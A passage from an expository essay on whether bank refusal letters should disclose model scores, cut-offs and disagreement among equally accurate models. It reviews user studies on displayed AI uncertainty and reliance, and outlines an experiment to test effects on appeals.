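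Trade secrecy is a weaker objection to this letter. The applicant would learn one score, one cut-off and one count, but not how the model weighs her data. A rival would need a great many letters, and the files behind them, to reconstruct the model. But a single letter would reveal the cut-off, and therefore how much risk the bank accepts. The 5-point band wouldn't hide that, so a bank with a real commercial reason for secrecy would also have to drop the 60% and say only that the refusal was borderline.

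Clearer letters might also bring more appeals than the staff can handle. In the earlier example, 10,000 refusals led to 280 appeals, and reviewers corrected 70 of the 100 errors that reached them. Suppose the new letter doubled the number of appeals from both wrongly and rightly refused people. The bank would then receive 560 appeals, including 200 from people it had wrongly refused. Reviewers would still correct at least as many errors as before unless overwork cut their success rate from 70% to below 35%. People would wait longer, but some of the extra work is quick, since a clerk who has checked a receipt can rerun the model in seconds.

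The most troubling possibility is that the bank will use disclosure as a disclaimer. In the second letter, for example, the bank knew enough to doubt the car loan, so it could have asked the lender about it before refusing. Instead it left the applicant to find and prove the error, and if she doesn't reply, the bank can claim that she had her chance. Each disclosure should therefore come with a duty. The bank should try to confirm any entry it doubts before it decides, and it should not treat silence as agreement. If it thinks that a split of 7 to 13 justifies a review on request, it can order the review without waiting for her to ask. The letter would then not need its third option, because an officer would have looked at her case before the bank wrote to her.

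## How do people react to uncertainty they can see?

The second letter is based on the assumption that a refused applicant will treat "7 would have approved you and 13 would have refused you" as a reason for another look at her file. She might instead ignore it, or conclude that the bank chooses borrowers at random. The most direct evidence comes from Meyer and colleagues, who told 358 American adults that equally good models can disagree and asked what they thought of this.

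### Telling people that models disagree

The researchers first had 199 other people rate 18 uses of AI by how much was at stake and how clear-cut the right answer was, then chose eight. Four were serious: finding tumours on scans, giving patients access to a preventive care plan, putting employees on probation and picking people for a tax audit. The other four were seat upgrades, rebooking passengers from an overfull flight, early access to a discount app and deleting fake reviews. Lending was among the 18 but was not chosen.

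Each respondent considered one use. The survey opened with a short lesson in which two programs each labelled four out of five pictures of cats and dogs correctly but got different pictures wrong. Respondents then read about an AI system that agreed with human experts "most of the time", and said how far they agreed that:

- it would make good decisions
- it would make fair decisions
- the organisation's use of it was appropriate
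- they would be comfortable if it made a decision about them

Next they learned that a second model agreed with the experts as often as the first did, but that the two models agreed with each other less often. They then rated the same four statements again.

On a scale from −3 to 3, the average of the four ratings hardly moved, and any change could easily have been due to chance. The two ratings about decisions fell by 0.12 on average, while the two about using the system rose by 0.13. Learning about the disagreement therefore made the outcomes seem slightly less fair without making the use of AI seem inappropriate. Philosophers and computer scientists had mostly worried about the procedure instead, arguing that picking one of many equally good models makes it arbitrary. But each shift is only about 2% of the scale's length, and the researchers had not planned to split the ratings this way.

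The order of the survey may also have hidden part of the effect. Before giving their first ratings, respondents had learned from the lesson about cats and dogs that such disagreement is common. The second ratings therefore capture only their reaction to a disagreement in this particular case. No comparison group answered twice without hearing about the second model, so some of the rise may come from repeating the questions. Meyer and colleagues consider three explanations for the flat average: experts may exaggerate the problem, laypeople may not grasp it, or the survey may have failed to capture what people think.

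Respondents had much firmer views about what should happen when the models disagree. Each made eight choices between two randomly selected options.

| What happens when the two models disagree | Share of pairings in which people chose it |
|---|---|
| A human expert decides | 80% |
| The organisation trains a more complex model and uses its answer | about 60% |
| The person gets the good outcome | 58% |
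| The organisation keeps the first model's answer | 42% |
| The person gets the bad outcome | 33% |
| The organisation picks an outcome at random | 28% |

The preference for a human was about 10 points stronger in the serious cases. People usually avoided options with a small drawback, such as waiting 15 minutes longer to see a doctor, but in three of the four serious cases the drawback made no clear difference. They were also more willing to give others the good outcome when the system gave a reward than when it imposed a penalty. A loan is closer to a reward, so a bank that approved its disputed applicants might have some public support.

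Respondents disliked keeping the first model's answer, which is what most organisations do, but they disliked a random choice more. Meyer and colleagues point out that the two are much the same for someone who deals with the system only once, since nobody chose the first model with that person in mind. Respondents may have felt that a fixed model is predictable and that somebody can be held responsible for it. If so, people object more to an arbitrary choice they can see than to one they can't, which gives a bank a reason not to disclose its 20 models.

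Before they saw any options, respondents also wrote down what they would do. Of the 358, 244 suggested a human decision and only 6 suggested asking the person concerned, for instance asking a passenger how they felt about being rebooked. The survey didn't offer an appeal as an option, so it can't show how an appeal would have compared with the other options.

### Does a human expert remove the luck?

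A field experiment partly supports the respondents' faith in people. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), admissions officers at a selective American college read applications alongside a score. For each of 19,545 cases, the researchers randomly chose which of two similarly accurate models supplied the score. Applicants given the more favourable score were not meaningfully more likely to be admitted, even when the two models disagreed substantially.

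The officers therefore largely removed the effect of which model happened to score an applicant. This doesn't show that they chose the right applicants, because the same result would appear if they had mostly ignored the score and relied on their own prejudice. The number of models that would have approved an applicant matters most in a rejection letter when software decides alone. If a loan officer's decision hardly depends on the score, telling the applicant that 7 of 20 models would have approved her exaggerates how close she came to approval.

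### Advice that people can ignore

Most experiments on displayed uncertainty study people who are using an AI system to answer a question. They measure whether the display changes how much people trust the system, how often they follow it, and how often they answer correctly.

The most encouraging result comes from an earlier study, *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), which gave 404 people eight hard yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four of the eight questions. For some, half the answers opened with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and for others with an impersonal one, such as "It's not clear, but it seems".

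Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, used a similar set-up with 192 people but replaced the hedges with numbers and graphics. One group saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer. Another saw a diagram of the arguments for and against it, with a score for each, and a third saw doubtful words shaded in red.

| Experiment | What people saw | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly |
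|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | No AI answers | 58.4% | 74.2% |
| | AI answers without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| | "I'm not sure, but…" | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| | "It's not clear, but…" | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| Villavicencio and colleagues | AI answers without uncertainty | 67.4% | 65.7% |
| | Score for the whole answer | 65.7% | 61.7% |
| | Score for each argument | 66.9% | 64.6% |
| | Shading on each word | 73.0% | 64.8% |

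First-person hedges made people agree with the AI less and answer more accurately, though only about as accurately as people who had no AI. They also lowered people's confidence in the AI's answers and their wish to use the system, but didn't change how trustworthy people thought it was in general. The effects of impersonal hedges were in the same direction but small enough to be due to chance.

The gain in accuracy is surprising because Kim and colleagues attached the hedges to answers at random, so a hedge was no guide to whether an answer was wrong. Rejecting more answers blindly would not have helped either, since the AI was right half the time and people would have rejected as many good answers as bad ones. They must have become better at telling which to reject, likely in part because they checked more. Those who saw first-person hedges reported searching the internet for 34% of the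 hedged answers and 23% of the others. Yet they did about equally well on both kinds, so the hedges may have made them more careful throughout.

In the 2026 experiment, none of the displays improved accuracy, and two had unwanted effects. Shading individual words made people agree with the AI more. Scoring each argument made people check less. They ran fewer searches and clicked on a source for 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group that saw no uncertainty. Trust in the AI did not change, but people who saw a score for the whole answer or for each argument became less confident in their own answers. Villavicencio and colleagues used the uncertainty that the AI model itself produced, and such models are often confident when they are wrong. Each level of detail also had its own graphic, so the diagram showing argument scores may have discouraged checking because it contained more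 to read, regardless of the scores.

Something similar happened in a test of a nurse-scheduling tool, though the test concerned explanations, not uncertainty. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) reports that users welcomed explanations of the tool's advice but accepted the advice no more often. Eye tracking suggested they looked at the explanation instead of the shift plan they were supposed to check. An applicant could likewise puzzle over a plot of 20 dots and never read the line about the car loan.

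### Is it better to hide doubtful content?

Do and Geyer (2025), in *Hide or Highlight*, asked 148 IBM employees to imagine they were journalists using AI-written biographies, in which 43% of the facts were wrong. Some saw the plain text. Others saw the wrong facts highlighted, the correct facts highlighted, the wrong facts removed, or the wrong facts replaced with something vaguer, such as "another country" instead of "Paris". Participants then judged whether statements about the person were true, and could check a Wikipedia page.

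Removing the wrong facts or making them vague raised trust from about 3.2 to 3.9 on a five-point scale, but highlighting them did not raise it. People judged 78% of statements correctly with the plain text, 66% with the wrong facts highlighted, 86% with them removed and 90% with them made vague. The difference between the plain text and highlighting could be due to chance.

These figures make hiding look more effective than it would be in practice, because people had labelled every fact in advance. The software therefore hid only real errors, and what remained was true. A real system would also hide some correct facts and leave some wrong ones in place.

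Even if hiding uncertainty works for a journalist, it would be bad for the refused applicant. The most doubtful item in her letter is the car loan that the bank has not confirmed. Leaving it out would make the letter look more reliable and might well make her trust the bank more, but it would also remove the one fact she needs for her appeal. Raising people's trust in a system is sensible if the system deserves it, but someone whose file is wrong is better off being suspicious of it.

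### Other tests of trust and reliance

Reyes, Batmaz and Kersten-Oertel (2025), in *Trusting AI*, showed 147 people still scenes from Pac-Man, Minesweeper and a penalty shoot-out, and asked what move they would make next. They saw each scene first with a plain prediction, such as the path a ghost would take, and then with the uncertainty drawn in, for example as arrows of different thickness. The paper's headline finding is that seeing uncertainty raised trust for 58% of people with negative attitudes to AI, or 25 of 43. Over the whole sample, the paper reports that trust rose for 48% and fell for 52%, but the 52% probably includes people whose trust didn't change, since the median change among those who liked AI was zero.

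A third of the participants changed their move in more than half the scenes, so the display affected reliance. The study did not measure whether the new moves were better. Thicker arrows had the largest effect on trust, but they appeared only in Pac-Man, so either the arrows or the game could explain the effect. Everyone also saw the uncertain version second, after they had had time to think about the scene.

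The result for medical staff is more positive. In *Uncertainty-Awareness in AI-Augmented Decision-Making*, Jaki, Jussupow and Benlian (2025) gave 101 healthcare professionals and advanced medical students diagnostic recommendations with no, moderate or high amounts of information about uncertainty. Both the moderate and high amounts helped participants understand what the system could do and reduced the mental effort of using it. Each of these effects was linked to more appropriate reliance, which means following good advice and rejecting bad advice. The high amount did not make the system seem any more transparent, and Jaki and colleagues recommend the moderate amount. These participants could compare the advice with their own training, which few people answering obscure medical questions online can do.

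Several studies suggest that displaying high certainty itself affects how people respond. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) found that people relied more on the AI and found the task less demanding when it displayed high confidence. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that people in a fact-checking experiment were more confident in their own decisions when the AI's certainty was high. Explaining the source of the AI's uncertainty changed neither their confidence nor how much they said they relied on it. *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024) found that people adjusted their reliance better when they saw well-calibrated uncertainty as frequencies, but they still relied on the AI too much, however the uncertainty was shown.

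These results add to the worry that the man whose record includes a namesake's court judgment would give up if he learned that none of the 20 models approved him.

### A refusal is not advice

These results don't translate directly to appeals. Accepting a wrong refusal does resemble following wrong advice, and appealing against a correct refusal resembles rejecting good advice. But a user who distrusts advice can choose another answer straight away, while an applicant who distrusts a bank's refusal still has no loan. She can only ask the bank to think again, which takes effort and may fail.

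Suppose the loan is worth 1,000 to her and an appeal takes an afternoon that she values at 100. Appealing is worthwhile if she thinks her chance of winning is above 10%. In the earlier example, people who sent proof of an error won 80% of the time. If she would have guessed 50% without any figures, she would appeal with or without the letter's numbers, even if they changed her opinion of the bank. If she would have guessed 5%, seeing the numbers could lead her to appeal. An experiment that measures trust can't detect this difference in behavior, and one that measures agreement with advice doesn't include such a threshold.

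The applicant also knows more about her own case than the participants knew about their questions. The medical experiments deliberately used questions that most laypeople can't answer, so a hedge was one of the few clues participants had. The applicant knows that she paid off her car, so she depends on such clues far less than someone with a correct file and a score near the cut-off.

The applicant also has different motives from someone answering a medical question for a small payment, who has no stake in whether the AI is right. She wants the refusal to be a mistake. She may focus on the 7 models and overlook the 13, or she may be discouraged and take 58% as a judgment of herself. Bauer and Gill (2023) note in *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* that regulators want organisations to disclose scores partly so that people can appeal. They examine how people respond to their scores, including whether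 scores can become self-fulfilling prophecies.

Even in the survey about disagreeing models, respondents never learned whether the two models disagreed about *them*, so they weren't in her position. Meyer and colleagues expect that fairness ratings would fall if respondents did learn this, and suggest testing it.

### What is known about the people affected

The closest evidence from decision subjects is the hiring experiment by Wang and colleagues. The error rate, a simple form of visible uncertainty, hardly changed how much job seekers valued an appeal or an explanation. Inattention probably doesn't explain this, since 92% of participants correctly recalled that the error rate had varied. But they were choosing a system in advance, so none of them had a rejection to contest. And a 20% error rate applies to everyone, so a person can't learn from it whether the decision about her was a mistake.

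Very little research examines how people's feelings about a decision affect what they do. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), a review of the field, found only a few studies of the consequences of perceived unfairness. One of them linked poor *interactional* fairness, roughly how respectfully and openly a company treats people, to a greater likelihood of suing the company. This suggests that a frank letter could give an applicant grounds to appeal but also make her less inclined to do so, because she feels well treated.

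No published experiment seems to have tested whether showing people how uncertain a decision about them is makes them more likely to appeal, or more likely to appeal when they are right.

### An experiment that would fill the gap

*Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2020) examined how fair online workers found an algorithm's decision about them. Researchers told the workers that an algorithm had processed their work history and that they had passed or failed a qualification. They also showed the workers the algorithm's error rates for different groups. An experiment on appeals could build on this design by adding something to win and a way to object.

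Suppose researchers offer online workers a 10-dollar bonus if software predicts, from a practice round and a short questionnaire, that they will pass a test. Everyone then takes the test, even those the software turned down, but nobody learns the result until the end. The researchers can therefore tell who was wrongly refused, which a bank never finds out. They also put mistakes into some files, for example by recording a practice score of 14 as 4, so that some refusals are wrong for a reason the person can spot. Afterwards they explain this and pay everyone who earned the bonus.

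Each refused worker would get one of four letters at random. The first would be an ordinary letter. The second would add the score, the cut-off and the count of models, the third would add the entries in the file, and the fourth would include both additions. To appeal, workers would have to fill in a ten-minute form, so that appealing would take some effort.

Counting appeals would not be enough. In the earlier example, 10,000 refusals led to 280 appeals, 100 of them from people whom the bank had wrongly refused. A new letter could change that in several ways:

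| Effect of the letter | Appeals by wrongly refused | Appeals by rightly refused | Share of appeals by wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 180 | 36% |
| Encourages everybody equally | 200 | 360 | 36% |
| Helps people judge their own case | 200 | 180 | 53% |
| Raises false hopes | 100 | 360 | 22% |

The second letter produces the most appeals, but the third uncovers just as many errors while wasting far less time. The researchers would therefore have to compare how the letter changes appeals in each group. They should also look separately at people whose planted mistake is so large that all 20 models refuse them, because the count of models might discourage these people in particular from appealing.

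The experiment would need nearly 2,700 refused people to compare two letters. Each letter would have to go to about 200 wrongly refused people to give an 80% chance of detecting a rise in their appeal rate from 10% to 20%, and to about 1,140 rightly refused people to give the same chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 4%. Fewer people would be enough if appeals were more common than in the example, as they probably would be when the form takes only ten minutes.

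A bank could run a version of this experiment with real refusals by randomly choosing which letter each refused applicant receives. The applicants would have far more at stake than a 10-dollar bonus, and the bank would learn how many people appealed and how many won under each letter. To learn whether people who didn't appeal had been wrongly refused, it would also have to recheck a random sample of their files.
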